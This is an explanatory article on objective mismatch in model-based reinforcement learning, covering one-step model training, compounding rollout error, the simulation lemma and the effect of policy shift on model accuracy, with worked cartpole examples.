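# Objective mismatch in model-based reinforcement learning: one-step model training and multi-step rollouts

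## What is a learned environment model trained to do, and what is it used for?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns, by acting and observing the results, to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of its environment, which is a function that predicts what will happen next if the agent takes a given action. The agent can then try actions in the model first, which saves a lot of trial and error on real equipment such as a robot arm. Most researchers train the model to predict the next step as accurately as possible, but the agent uses it to find actions that earn a lot of reward over many steps. The gap between these two aims is called objective mismatch.

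### States, rewards and values on a cart with a pole

In cartpole, a standard toy problem, a cart runs along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent pushes the cart to keep the pole from falling. *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, describes the *state* as four numbers: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle and the speed at which that angle changes. The *action* is a push of fixed force, left or right. The *reward* is +1 for every step. An episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

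A *policy* is a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. "Push towards the side the pole leans to" is a policy. The *return* is the sum of rewards along a trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

With γ = 0.99, a policy that keeps the pole up for all 500 steps has a return of about 99.3, and one that drops it after 50 steps has a return of about 39.5.

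The *value function* gives the expected return from a given state under a given policy. Value and reward can differ a lot. At the start of an episode, an upright, motionless pole and a pole at 11.9 degrees that is falling fast both give a reward of +1 on the next step. But under a good policy, the upright pole has a value of about 99, while the falling one has a value of 1 because the episode is about to end.

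Much of the research uses a harder variant, swing-up, in which the pole starts hanging down and the agent must swing it upright. The state still has four dimensions, and the action still has one.

### The one-step loss

The raw material for a dynamics model is a record of transitions: a state $s$, the action $a$ that the agent took there, and the state $s'$ that followed. The model is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, give the simplest loss, the squared error between the predicted and the observed next state:

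$$\sum_{i}\left\|f_\theta(s_i,a_i)-s'_i\right\|^2$$

The other common form has the network output a probability distribution, typically a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², and penalises it for giving low probability to what happened. This is the negative log-likelihood. For a single state variable, and leaving out constants, it comes to

$$\frac{(\mu-s')^2}{\sigma^2}+\log\sigma^2$$

Suppose the predicted mean is off by 0.1. The loss is about −3.6 if the network predicts σ = 0.1, about 91 if it predicts σ = 0.01, which is overconfident, and 0.01 if it predicts σ = 1. So the loss is lowest when the network's predicted uncertainty matches its actual errors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) point out that squared error is the special case in which the variance is fixed at one. Their system, PETS,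 trains five of these networks on different resamplings of the data, so that disagreement among them shows where data are scarce.

Both are one-step losses. Each prediction starts from a state the agent actually visited, and the loss compares it with the state that came next.

The model is trained inside a loop, which *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) summarizes as interacting with the environment and storing the data, updating the model, updating the policy, and repeating. PETS starts with one trial of random actions and fits its networks to the data. It then uses the fitted model to run the next trial, adds the new transitions to the dataset, and fits the networks again.

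### Planning with the model

One use of the model is model-predictive control, which searches for good actions afresh at every step, often with the cross-entropy method. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020), which named the problem, applies this method to cartpole with the settings below.

1. Observe the current state of the real system.
2. Draw 400 candidate sequences of 25 actions each from a Gaussian distribution.
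3. Run each sequence through the model: predict the next state, feed that prediction back in with the next action, and so on for 25 steps. Add up the rewards of the predicted states.
4. Keep the 40 sequences with the highest totals and refit the Gaussian's mean and variance to them.
5. Do this five times in all, so that the candidates crowd into the promising region.
6. Carry out only the first action of the resulting plan, observe the real state that follows, and start again.

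That makes 5 × 400 × 25 = 50,000 predicted steps for one push of the cart, and ten million over a trial of 200 pushes. Step 3 also needs a reward for each predicted state. Wei and colleagues assume the agent knows the reward function, but other systems learn it alongside the dynamics.

The refitting in step 4 helps the planner find better actions. Chua and colleagues compared the cross-entropy method with plain random sampling on half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and the cross-entropy method did much better. Both methods had 2,500 samples and used the simulator itself in place of a learned model. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the cross-entropy method to a real robot arm. Its model predicts an abstract representation of the camera image, and its planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome is close to the representation of a goal image. *RoboJEPA* (2026) still calls sampling planners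 of this kind "the workhorses" of high-dimensional action search.

### Training a policy on simulated data

The model can instead generate simulated experience for the agent to learn from, an idea that goes back to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990. In its simplest version, Dyna-Q, the agent takes a real step and uses the outcome to update both its model and its estimate of how valuable each action is in each state. Then it picks states and actions from its memory, uses the model to generate what would follow, and updates the value estimates as if those simulated steps had really happened. The agent can take dozens of simulated steps for each real one.

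Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, built a widely known modern version called MBPO. It samples states from the store of real data, rolls the model forward a few steps from each using actions from the current policy, puts the results in a separate store of simulated data, and trains the policy on that store. According to Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, state-of-the-art model-based methods now train their policies on simulated rollouts. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained one such agent, Dreamer 4, to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent learned from a fixed set of recordings, without playing the game during training. In the last phase, when the policy improves by trial and error inside the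 model, Hafner and colleagues keep the central network that predicts the game frozen.

A planner repeats its search at every decision, while a trained policy selects an action immediately but retains the effects of the model's errors from training.

### Two problems, one of which contains the reward

Lambert and colleagues wrote the two halves of the procedure next to each other. In slightly simplified notation, training solves

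$$\arg\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)$$

and control solves

$$\arg\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}}\ \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's probability distribution over next states and T is the planning horizon.

| | Training the model | Choosing actions |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | the parameters θ | the actions |
| What scores well | high probability for the recorded next state | high predicted reward, summed over the horizon |
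| Where a prediction starts | a recorded state | the current state, then the model's own output |
| Whose actions | those of past policies | those now under consideration |
| Does reward appear? | no | yes |

The reward $r$ appears only in the control problem. The parameters θ appear in both the training and control problems, but control treats them as fixed and affects training only through the new data it provides for the next round. This is objective mismatch in its formal sense. Practitioners optimise likelihood and hope that doing so will also increase return.

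A more accurate model often does lead to better planning, and there is good reason to expect this. With a perfect model, predicted return would equal real return. For imperfect models, Wei and colleagues cite a version of a classical result, the simulation lemma, that bounds the difference between the two returns by one term that grows with the model's one-step error and another that grows with the distance between the current policy and the policy that collected the data. Both terms contain the factor 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so the bound is of little use unless the error is tiny and the policy has barely changed. Keeping the policy close to the old one also conflicts with the goal of improving it. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) states that a model that is accurate everywhere is sufficient for planning but not necessary, and that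 it is not achievable with finite capacity.

In practice, improving a model's predictions does not always improve the planner's return. Lambert and colleagues found only a loose link between likelihood and reward in their experiments. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) describes a simulated lunar lander in which the model's prediction error kept falling while the planner's return could rise and then collapse.

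In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) later borrowed the term "objective mismatch" for a different problem. In chatbots that learn from human feedback, the mismatch is among a learned reward model, the chatbot's training and its evaluation.

### An inheritance from system identification

Lambert and colleagues trace the practice of training the model separately from the controller to system identification, in which engineers fit a model to measurements of a machine and then use it to design a controller. Gammelli and colleagues also describe the basic fit-then-plan scheme as essentially system identification. According to Lambert and colleagues, the separation in system identification assumes that the measurements cover every combination of state and action, that data are practically unlimited, and that the resulting model holds globally, for any task.

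Reinforcement learning meets none of these conditions. Full coverage is laborious even for cartpole, for which Lambert and colleagues built a grid dataset of 16,807 points (7⁵, or seven values for each of the four state variables and the one action). The same grid for half-cheetah, which has 17 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions, would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ points. An agent's own data cover far less than a full grid because they cluster along the paths it takes towards its goal.

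Model-based methods are attractive mainly because they need little data. PETS learned each of its four benchmark tasks in under 100 trials, and Lambert and colleagues' cartpole dataset, taken from the agent's own successful runs, has 3,780 points.

It is less clear that giving up a globally valid model does harm. An agent with one task can do very well with a model that is accurate only near the states that task involves, and Lambert and colleagues concede that researchers in this field rarely test their models on anything else. The planner did worse, though, the further they moved the cart's target position from the one used in training. If the agent needs only local accuracy, a loss that weights every recorded transition equally uses model capacity on transitions that matter little to the task. This equal weighting looks like the part of the inherited training method most open to improvement.

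Control engineers were already aware of this problem. In the title of a 1996 paper that Lambert and colleagues cite, Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne claim that closed-loop identification, done with a controller already running, gives better performance for control design.

### Horizon, distribution and metric

The literature uses "objective mismatch" rather loosely. Wei and colleagues list the growth of errors over long rollouts among its main manifestations, yet their survey leaves out a family of methods designed to reduce those errors. Their reason is that these methods do not address the underlying source, the misaligned objectives. It helps to split the term into three gaps.

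The *horizon* gap is the difference between predicting one step and predicting many. Of the 50,000 predicted steps used to choose each push of the cart, only 2,000 start from the real current state. The other 48,000 start from a state the model predicted, including any error in that prediction, and the one-step loss never tests the model on such states. The size of the gap depends on the method. Dyna-Q simulates single steps from remembered real states, so the model never predicts from its own output, though the model's errors still affect the value estimates.

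The *distribution* gap is the difference between the states in the training data, which earlier policies collected, and the states the current policy visits. In swing-up, a first trial of random pushes leaves the pole hanging near the bottom most of the time. A model fitted to that trial can have a very low average error and still be nearly useless around the upright position, where the next policy is meant to bring the pole.

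The *metric* gap is between error in the state and loss of reward, and it would remain even with one-step predictions and perfectly representative data. In the balancing task, an episode ends when the pole tilts past 0.2095 radians. Suppose the pole will be at 0.22 radians and the model predicts 0.20. The squared error is only 0.0004, but the model misses the end of the episode, and the agent will not receive any of the reward predicted after that point. Now suppose the model misplaces the cart by half a unit near the middle of the track. The squared error is 0.25, which is 625 times as large, but it changes no reward as long as the cart stays clear of the ends, because the forces on the pole do not depend on the cart's position. Rescaling the variables changes the ratio, but no fixed rescaling can reflect a threshold at one particular angle. The likelihood loss divides each squared error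 by the predicted variance, which weights it by how predictable the variable is rather than by its effect on reward. A longer training horizon does not help either, because training on 25-step predictions would still penalize the error in the cart's position more.

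## Why do small one-step errors grow over a long rollout?

In a rollout, the model predicts from its own earlier predictions, including their errors. How much those errors grow depends on how far apart two nearby states end up one step later, which the one-step loss does not measure. Old errors fade if the dynamics bring nearby states closer together, although the model keeps making new ones. But if the dynamics drive nearby states apart, a tiny error can grow large enough to make the forecast useless within a few dozen steps.

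### The error after h steps

Write $f$ for the true dynamics and $\hat f$ for the model, and suppose for now that both are deterministic. Start both from the same state, apply the same actions to both, and let $e_h$ be the distance between the predicted state $\hat s_h$ and the real state $s_h$ after $h$ steps. To see what one more step does, add and subtract $\hat f(s_h,a_h)$, which is what the model would have predicted from the real state:

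$$e_{h+1}\le\left\|\hat f(\hat s_h,a_h)-\hat f(s_h,a_h)\right\|+\left\|\hat f(s_h,a_h)-f(s_h,a_h)\right\|$$

The first term is the old error after its passage through the model. The second is a fresh one-step error, the kind that training minimises. Suppose the fresh error never exceeds ε, and the model never stretches the distance between two states by more than a factor L, known as its *Lipschitz constant*. Then

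$$e_{h+1}\le L\,e_h+\varepsilon$$

Since $e_0=0$, the first few bounds are ε, then ε(1 + L), then ε(1 + L + L²), and in general

$$e_h\le\varepsilon\,\frac{L^h-1}{L-1}$$

or simply $h\varepsilon$ when L = 1. With ε = 0.01 the bound comes to:

| L | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 11.6 |

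The three cases have similar bounds at 10 steps, but by 50 steps a difference of 0.2 in L changes the bound by a factor of more than 100.

Better training helps much less in the last row than it does at L = 1. Suppose a forecast becomes useless once its error could reach 1. At L = 1, this happens after 100 steps, and halving ε doubles that to 200. At L = 1.1, it happens after 26 steps, and halving ε extends that only to 32.

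### Stability of the system, stability of the model

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general version of this bound, in which L is the smaller of the model's Lipschitz constant and the real system's. The real system's constant comes from splitting the error the other way, by adding and subtracting $f(\hat s_h,a_h)$. The error from earlier steps then passes through the real dynamics, so a stable system damps it even if the model would not.

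In this second version, however, the new error arises at $\hat s_h$, a state the model predicted. Asadi and colleagues can use either version because they assume that the error bound ε holds at every state and action. One-step training checks the error only at real states, so only the first version applies, and it depends on the model's own L. A network fitted to a stable machine may still greatly stretch distances between states away from its data, so the machine's stability doesn't prevent errors from growing over the rollout.

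The rollout error can reach this worst-case bound. If the true dynamics multiply the state by K and the model does the same but adds a constant error at each step, the errors all point in the same direction and their sum equals the bound. The total grows more slowly when the errors partly cancel.

When transitions are random, Asadi and colleagues measure error with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. To show why this choice matters, they suppose that the real environment moves a state up or down by $c_1$ at random, while the model moves it by $c_2$. The Wasserstein distance is $|c_1-c_2|$, which shrinks as the model improves. The total-variation distance, which is the share of probability in the wrong place, stays at its maximum of 1 until $c_1$ and $c_2$ are equal.

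They also tested whether limiting L helps. For cartpole, they trained networks on 15,000 transitions with various caps on the size of the weights, which restrict how much a network can stretch distances. They then trained a policy inside each model and ran it on the real task. An intermediate cap worked best on both cartpole and a pendulum task. Presumably a tight cap raises ε because the model can't represent the pole falling away from upright, while a loose cap lets errors grow.

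### The simulation lemma

A wrong state matters only if it leads to a wrong return, which is the error that the simulation lemma bounds. Kearns and Singh published the lemma in 2002. Let $P^*(\cdot\mid s,a)$ be the real distribution over next states and $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ the model's. The L1 distance between them adds up the differences in probability over all next states. It is 0 if they agree and 2 if they do not overlap at all, which makes it twice the total-variation distance. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the lemma in this form, for a known reward function:

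$$\left|J^*(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\right|\le\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\left\|P(\cdot\mid s,a)-P^*(\cdot\mid s,a)\right\|_1$$

Here $J^*(\pi)$ is the real return of a policy π, and $\hat J(\pi)$ is its return in the model. $V_{\max}=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible return if rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The average is over $d^\pi$, the occupancy of π in the real environment. The training data usually come from other policies, a problem the next section covers.

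To see why this holds, imagine a hybrid trajectory that follows the real environment for the first $t$ steps and the model from then on. With $t=0$ it is a pure rollout, and as $t$ grows it turns into a real trajectory. Moving the switch from $t$ to $t+1$ alters a single transition: one next state now comes from $P^*$ where it used to come from $P$, and everything after that still happens in the model. So the return changes by $\gamma^{t+1}$ times the difference in the average value of that next state. Adding up the changes for all $t$ gives an exact expression,

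$$J^*(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\sum_{s'}\left(P^*(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\right)\hat V^\pi(s')$$

where $\hat V^\pi$ is the policy's value function inside the model. No value exceeds $V_{\max}$, so each inner sum is at most $V_{\max}$ times the L1 distance, and the lemma follows.

Unlike in the earlier bound, nothing here grows exponentially, because the lemma already assumes the maximum error at every step after the first mistake. Once a simulated trajectory lands in a wrong state, however close to the right one, each later step counts as completely wrong, and further model errors cannot make it count as worse.

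The lemma's bound on the error in the return grows linearly or quadratically with the effective horizon, depending on the units. The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ), or 100 steps at γ = 0.99. If ε now stands for the average L1 error, the bound is linear when measured as a share of the largest possible return, $V_{\max}$, because the error is then at most ε/(1−γ). In units of the largest reward, the bound is quadratic, $R_{\max}\,\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, because $V_{\max}$ contains another factor of 1/(1−γ).

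With γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, the largest possible return is 100. A model with an average L1 error of 0.01 would be very good, since it misplaces only half a percent of the probability at a typical step. Yet the lemma's bound for this model is 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, which is uninformative because every return lies between 0 and 100 anyway.

Some of this is slack in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument charges the model for a fresh ε of misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track the overlap between the real and simulated state distributions instead, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$. With known rewards of at most 1, their bound is

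$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}$$

Their ε is the largest error at any state, not an average, so the comparison below assumes an L1 error of 0.01 everywhere.

| γ | Largest possible return | Jiang's form | Original lemma with its exact constant | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

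No proof can improve on the bound in the last column without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In the real environment, one state gives a reward of 1 per step forever. In the model, that state has a 0.005 probability per step of moving to a state with zero value. At γ = 0.99, the real return is 100 and the predicted return is 66.9, so an error of 0.005 in the one-step transition probability makes the predicted return about a third too low.

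An agent that picks the policy that looks best in the model can lose up to twice the value error for a single policy, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one.

### Jiang's puzzle

By these standards, model-based methods should have a good reputation. Jiang notes that linear growth is about the best that any method can achieve if it learns from single transitions. Popular model-free methods, which learn values or policies directly from experience, often have a quadratic bound where model-based planning has a linear one. Yet practitioners regard compounding error as a particular weakness of model-based methods. (Jiang warns that his descriptions of common practice come from anecdotes, so this half of the puzzle is softer than the other.)

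Jiang offers one possible explanation, that the accumulation is fine but the one-step error is the wrong kind. The lemma needs a small L1 distance, which in theory can be achieved by maximising likelihood with a stochastic model, given enough data and a model class that contains the truth. In deep reinforcement learning, according to Jiang, it is much more common to predict a single next state and minimise its squared error, and a small squared error does not imply a small L1 distance.

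For example, suppose the pole's next angle is exactly 0.2200 radians and the model predicts 0.2210. The squared error is only one millionth, but the L1 distance is 2, the largest it can be, because the real and predicted distributions put all their probability on different points. Now suppose the real angle has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model has the right noise but the same error of 0.001 in the mean. The two distributions nearly coincide, and the L1 distance is about 0.008. The lemma's measure of model error therefore depends on the noise as well as the error in the mean.

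Jiang's remark that very few works train a stochastic model by likelihood is hard to reconcile with PETS, which does so with its Gaussian networks. But this training doesn't make the L1 error small if the real transitions have no noise, because a Gaussian of any width still has an L1 distance of 2 from a single point. As empirical support, Jiang cites Erik Talvitie's 2017 finding that models of raw pixels drift into configurations the real system can never produce, which should rarely happen if the L1 error were small.

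Why, then, do models trained on squared error work at all? Jiang's suggestion is smoothness. Suppose the value function inside the model satisfies

$$\left|\hat V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(\tilde s)\right|\le L_V\,\|s-\tilde s\|$$

for all pairs of states, so that nearby states have similar values. In the deterministic case, the inner sum in the exact expression above is just the difference in value between the real and predicted next states, which is now at most $L_V$ times the distance between them. The error in the return is therefore at most $\gamma L_V/(1-\gamma)$ times the average prediction error. With γ = 0.99, $L_V$ = 1 and a prediction error of 0.01, that is about 1 out of 100, a useful guarantee at last.

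Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar bound for rollouts of fixed length. The error in the estimated value is at most a smoothness constant times the discounted sum of the one-step errors along the real trajectory. Although the bound adds up the one-step errors, the smoothness constant can be large, and it too depends on the model's stability. Asadi and colleagues show that value iteration in a model with Lipschitz constant L produces a value function whose Lipschitz constant is at most $K_R/(1-\gamma L)$, where $K_R$ is the Lipschitz constant of the reward. Take $K_R$ = 1 and γ = 0.99. At L = 0.9 this limit is about 9, and a prediction error of 0.01 can shift the return by about 9 out of 100. At L = 1 the limit is 100, and the bound on the return is again 99. At L = 1.1 the product γL exceeds 1 and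 the guarantee no longer holds.

The condition holds in the textbook case of linear control with quadratic costs, because the value function is quadratic in the state. Cartpole violates it at the angle limit, where the episode ends. Under a good policy, a pole at 0.209 radians that is swinging back towards upright can have a value near 99, but at 0.210 radians the episode is over and the value is zero.

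Jiang also points out that the condition concerns the value function in the learned model, not the one in the real environment. This helps designers, who can inspect and constrain a model but must accept the environment as it is.

### Which properties drive the error in experiments?

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) went beyond theoretical bounds and measured how errors actually grow, varying one property at a time. They mainly used artificial linear systems with three state variables, a random action and a little noise. They could set each system's eigenvalues, which determine whether a disturbance dies out (below 1 in size) or grows (above 1). For each setting, they trained ordinary networks with two hidden layers on 100 trajectories and tested them on 100 others. They also used simulated cartpole, robot-arm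 and quadrotor tasks, plus recordings from a real 27-gram quadrotor and a real walking robot.

The system's dynamics had the strongest effect. For clearly stable systems, the error did not compound and soon settled at a steady level. The error rose quickly as the eigenvalues approached 1, and above 1 it diverged too fast to compute or plot sensibly.

This roughly matches the recursion, though the recursion overestimates how much errors grow. Many of these systems have eigenvalues well below 1 but still increase the distance between some states in a single step, because the state variables affect one another. Their Lipschitz constant therefore exceeds 1, and the bound grows without limit even though the actual disturbance grows only briefly and then dies away.

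Much like a larger ε in the formula, more noise raised the level of the error but did not make predictions diverge faster. The number of state variables also had little effect on the rate of growth. Going from 3 to 81 variables made errors grow rapidly at first, but only because larger random matrices also amplify the state more. When the amplification was capped, the rate stayed the same.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra found that changing the network's size, the amount of data or the scaling of inputs made little difference for the linear systems. The choice of model mattered on the robotic tasks, but the ranking of models changed from task to task.

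The levelling-off does not by itself show that the models predict well. On the linear systems, a model that predicts zero at every step did about as well as the neural networks. A stable system under random pushes stays near zero, so any forecast that also stays near zero has a bounded error. The study also drew new system matrices for each trajectory, so the networks could not have learned the exact effect of an action. Lambert, Pister and Calandra say that the error usually levels off only after the predictions have become useless for control. In the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, nearby trajectories separate exponentially but never leave a bounded region, so the prediction error stays bounded too, at about the width of that region.

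In most of the tests, the model received the actions recorded in the real trajectory. In a test reported in the appendix, the controller instead chose each action from the predicted state, and the error on the simulated robots rose about tenfold. In the recursion, a wrong state now affects the next prediction both through the dynamics and through the action chosen from it, so the worst-case L is larger. MBPO and other methods that train a policy on simulated data also choose actions from predicted states, so error curves computed with recorded actions probably understate their rollout error.

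### Measurements since 2022

No remedy has eliminated compounding error, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026). But newer measurements suggest model design matters more than the 2022 study implied.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, rolled out models of half-cheetah, the two-legged runner, with and without layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a network's internal features to a fixed length. The predicted states blew up after about 10 steps without it, but stayed bounded over hundreds of steps with it. Their model predicts the change in the state as a weighted sum of $k$ internal features, and normalisation limits that change to $\sqrt{k}\,\|W\|$, where $W$ holds the weights. After H steps, the prediction can have moved at most H times this amount. This rules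 out exponential blow-up, although the forecast can still be wrong within those limits. The real runner's states do not explode, so the instability came from the model, which the first version of the recursion allows for.

In the same paper, a rollout also stops once the 100 networks in the ensemble disagree more than they ever did on the training data. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task, compared with a few steps in MBPO. Longer rollouts worked better, and a stricter cut-off that shortened them reduced scores to nearly zero on 16 datasets.

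Short rollouts have an error of their own, because an agent has to add an estimated value at the end of each rollout for the rewards it did not simulate, and that estimate tends to be too high. At γ = 0.99, the estimate's weight is 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256. Ni and colleagues balance this error against compounding error. Their agent does not penalize unfamiliar actions, as most rival methods do to keep these estimates down. On the main set of locomotion tasks, it averaged 80.1, against 83.6 for the best of those rivals. Long rollouts from one-step models are therefore workable, which few people would have guessed from the bounds, but they are not clearly better.

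On simulated quadrotors, *SkyJEPA* (2026) compares a model that predicts in an abstract representation with a more conventional baseline. Around step 30, each additional step added about 0.06 to the first model's pose error and 0.14 to the baseline's.

A model whose error grows quickly can still have the smaller error, however. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of model on simple physical scenes without noise and had each predict 90 steps ahead. One was a neural ODE, which learns the equations of motion and integrates them. Its error grew exponentially with the horizon, while the errors of the other three grew more slowly. Li and colleagues suspect that this is because the neural ODE computes each state from the previous one alone. Yet it had the lowest average error over the 90 steps on three of the four physics tasks they tabulate. In a task with a rotating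 body, its error was about 0.0000001, against 0.0012 for the runner-up. Its one-step error ε was so small that its average error stayed lower despite 90 steps of exponential growth.

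## How does a changing policy make the model less accurate where it matters?

The simulation lemma averages the model's error over the states and actions that the current policy visits, but training averages it over the data buffer, which earlier policies filled. Every policy update can widen this distribution gap.

### Occupancy and the data buffer

The occupancy of a policy π is the share of its time that it spends on each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less:

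$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\left[p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2 p_2(s,a)+\cdots\right]$$

Here $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that π is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. Running π, stopping after each step with probability 1−γ, and recording the last state and action gives a sample from the occupancy. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the weight. The return equals the average reward under $d^\pi$ divided by 1−γ, so two policies with the same occupancy have the same return. *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites a theorem from 2008 that policies and occupancies correspond one to one when the start states and dynamics are fixed. So an update that changes what the policy does in any state it visits also changes the occupancy.

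The data in the buffer come from a mixture of the occupancies of all past policies. In the set-up of *Live in the Moment* (Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2022), each policy acts for 250 steps before the next one takes over. After 50,000 steps, the buffer contains data from 200 policies, and the newest policy contributed 0.5% of it.

In the balancing version of cartpole, the early policies might all drop the pole after about 20 steps. In most of their data, the pole is tilting away from upright and speeding up, and the cart is near the middle of the track because it has had no time to move far. A later policy might balance the pole for 500 steps. The pole then keeps swinging back towards upright, which is rare in the early data, and the cart drifts towards the ends of the track, which the early data may not cover at all.

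Now suppose that 95% of the buffer shows falling and 5% shows recovery, that the balancing policy has these proportions reversed, and that the network is too small to fit both well. Training has to choose between two models:

| | Error while falling | Error while recovering | Average over the buffer | Average for the balancing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.096 |
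| Model B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.021 |

Model A does better than model B on the one-step loss, with half the average error over the buffer, but its error for the balancing policy is nearly five times B's.

In the example, the network has too little data on recovery, and its limited capacity forces it to trade accuracy in one region for accuracy in another. The only real remedy for the first problem is to collect more data. Reweighting the existing data can change the trade-off between regions, but it can't supply missing transitions. If the network could represent the true dynamics exactly and had unlimited data covering every relevant state, reweighting would make no difference, because the same model would be best everywhere.

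### A bound with a term for the policy

The version of the simulation lemma that Wei and colleagues cite, by Xu and colleagues (2020), measures the model's error on the training data and adds a term for the distance between the policies:

$$\left|J^*(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\right|\le\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_m}+\frac{2\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}$$

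Both ε's are upper limits on a KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they agree. In the model term, $\varepsilon_m$ bounds the divergence between the real and predicted next-state distributions, averaged over the behaviour policy's occupancy. Maximising likelihood on the buffer reduces this average divergence. In the policy term, $\varepsilon_\pi$ bounds the divergence between the current policy and the behaviour policy at the state where they differ most, which better model training does not change. The factor of 2 appears because changing the policy can alter the return in both the real environment and the model, and the proof must allow for those changes being in opposite directions.

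Suppose the old policy pushes the cart left half the time, and the new one pushes it left 57% of the time. That is a divergence of about 0.01. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the policy term is

$$2\sqrt2\times0.99\times10{,}000\times\sqrt{0.01}\approx2{,}800$$

while the largest possible return is 100. To bring the term down to 100, the divergence would have to fall to about 0.000013, which allows the new policy to push left only about 50.25% of the time.

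The term is so large because small differences in action can add up until the two policies visit completely different states. If the policies choose differently on 7% of steps, the chance that they agree for 100 steps in a row is less than one in a thousand. The proof has to treat every state after the first disagreement as potentially outside the model's training data. In cartpole, though, most single pushes in the wrong direction have little effect, because the next few pushes correct them. The policy term would also stay at 2,800 even if the model were perfect everywhere, because the bound uses no information about accuracy outside the training data. The bound therefore shows that error can grow as the policy moves away from its data, but gives almost no information about how much.

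The bound is also hard to use as a training rule. Wei and colleagues point out that keeping $\varepsilon_\pi$ small requires knowing the behaviour policy in every state. That policy keeps changing in online learning, and it is often unknown for a fixed dataset.

### Why one batch can fail and repeated collection can work

Control engineers often collect data, design a controller, watch it fail, and go back for more data where the model was poor. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this practice into an algorithm with a guarantee. "Agnostic" means they do not assume that any model in the chosen class is correct. For example, no linear model describes a helicopter exactly, however much data is used to fit it.

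They start with the single-batch method: sample state-action pairs from an exploration distribution ν, fit a model, and compute a policy $\hat\pi$ that does well in it. Ross and Bagnell work with costs, so a lower J is better. For any rival policy π′, they prove

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi')+\varepsilon_{oc}+\frac{c^{\hat\pi}+c^{\pi'}}{2}\,H\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon_{oc}$ is the amount by which π′ beats $\hat\pi$ inside the model, ε is the average L1 error on the training distribution, and H is γ/(1−γ)² times the range of the costs. The mismatch factor $c^\pi$ is the largest value of $d^\pi(s,a)/\nu(s,a)$ over all states and actions. It is large if π spends much of its time somewhere that ν rarely samples.

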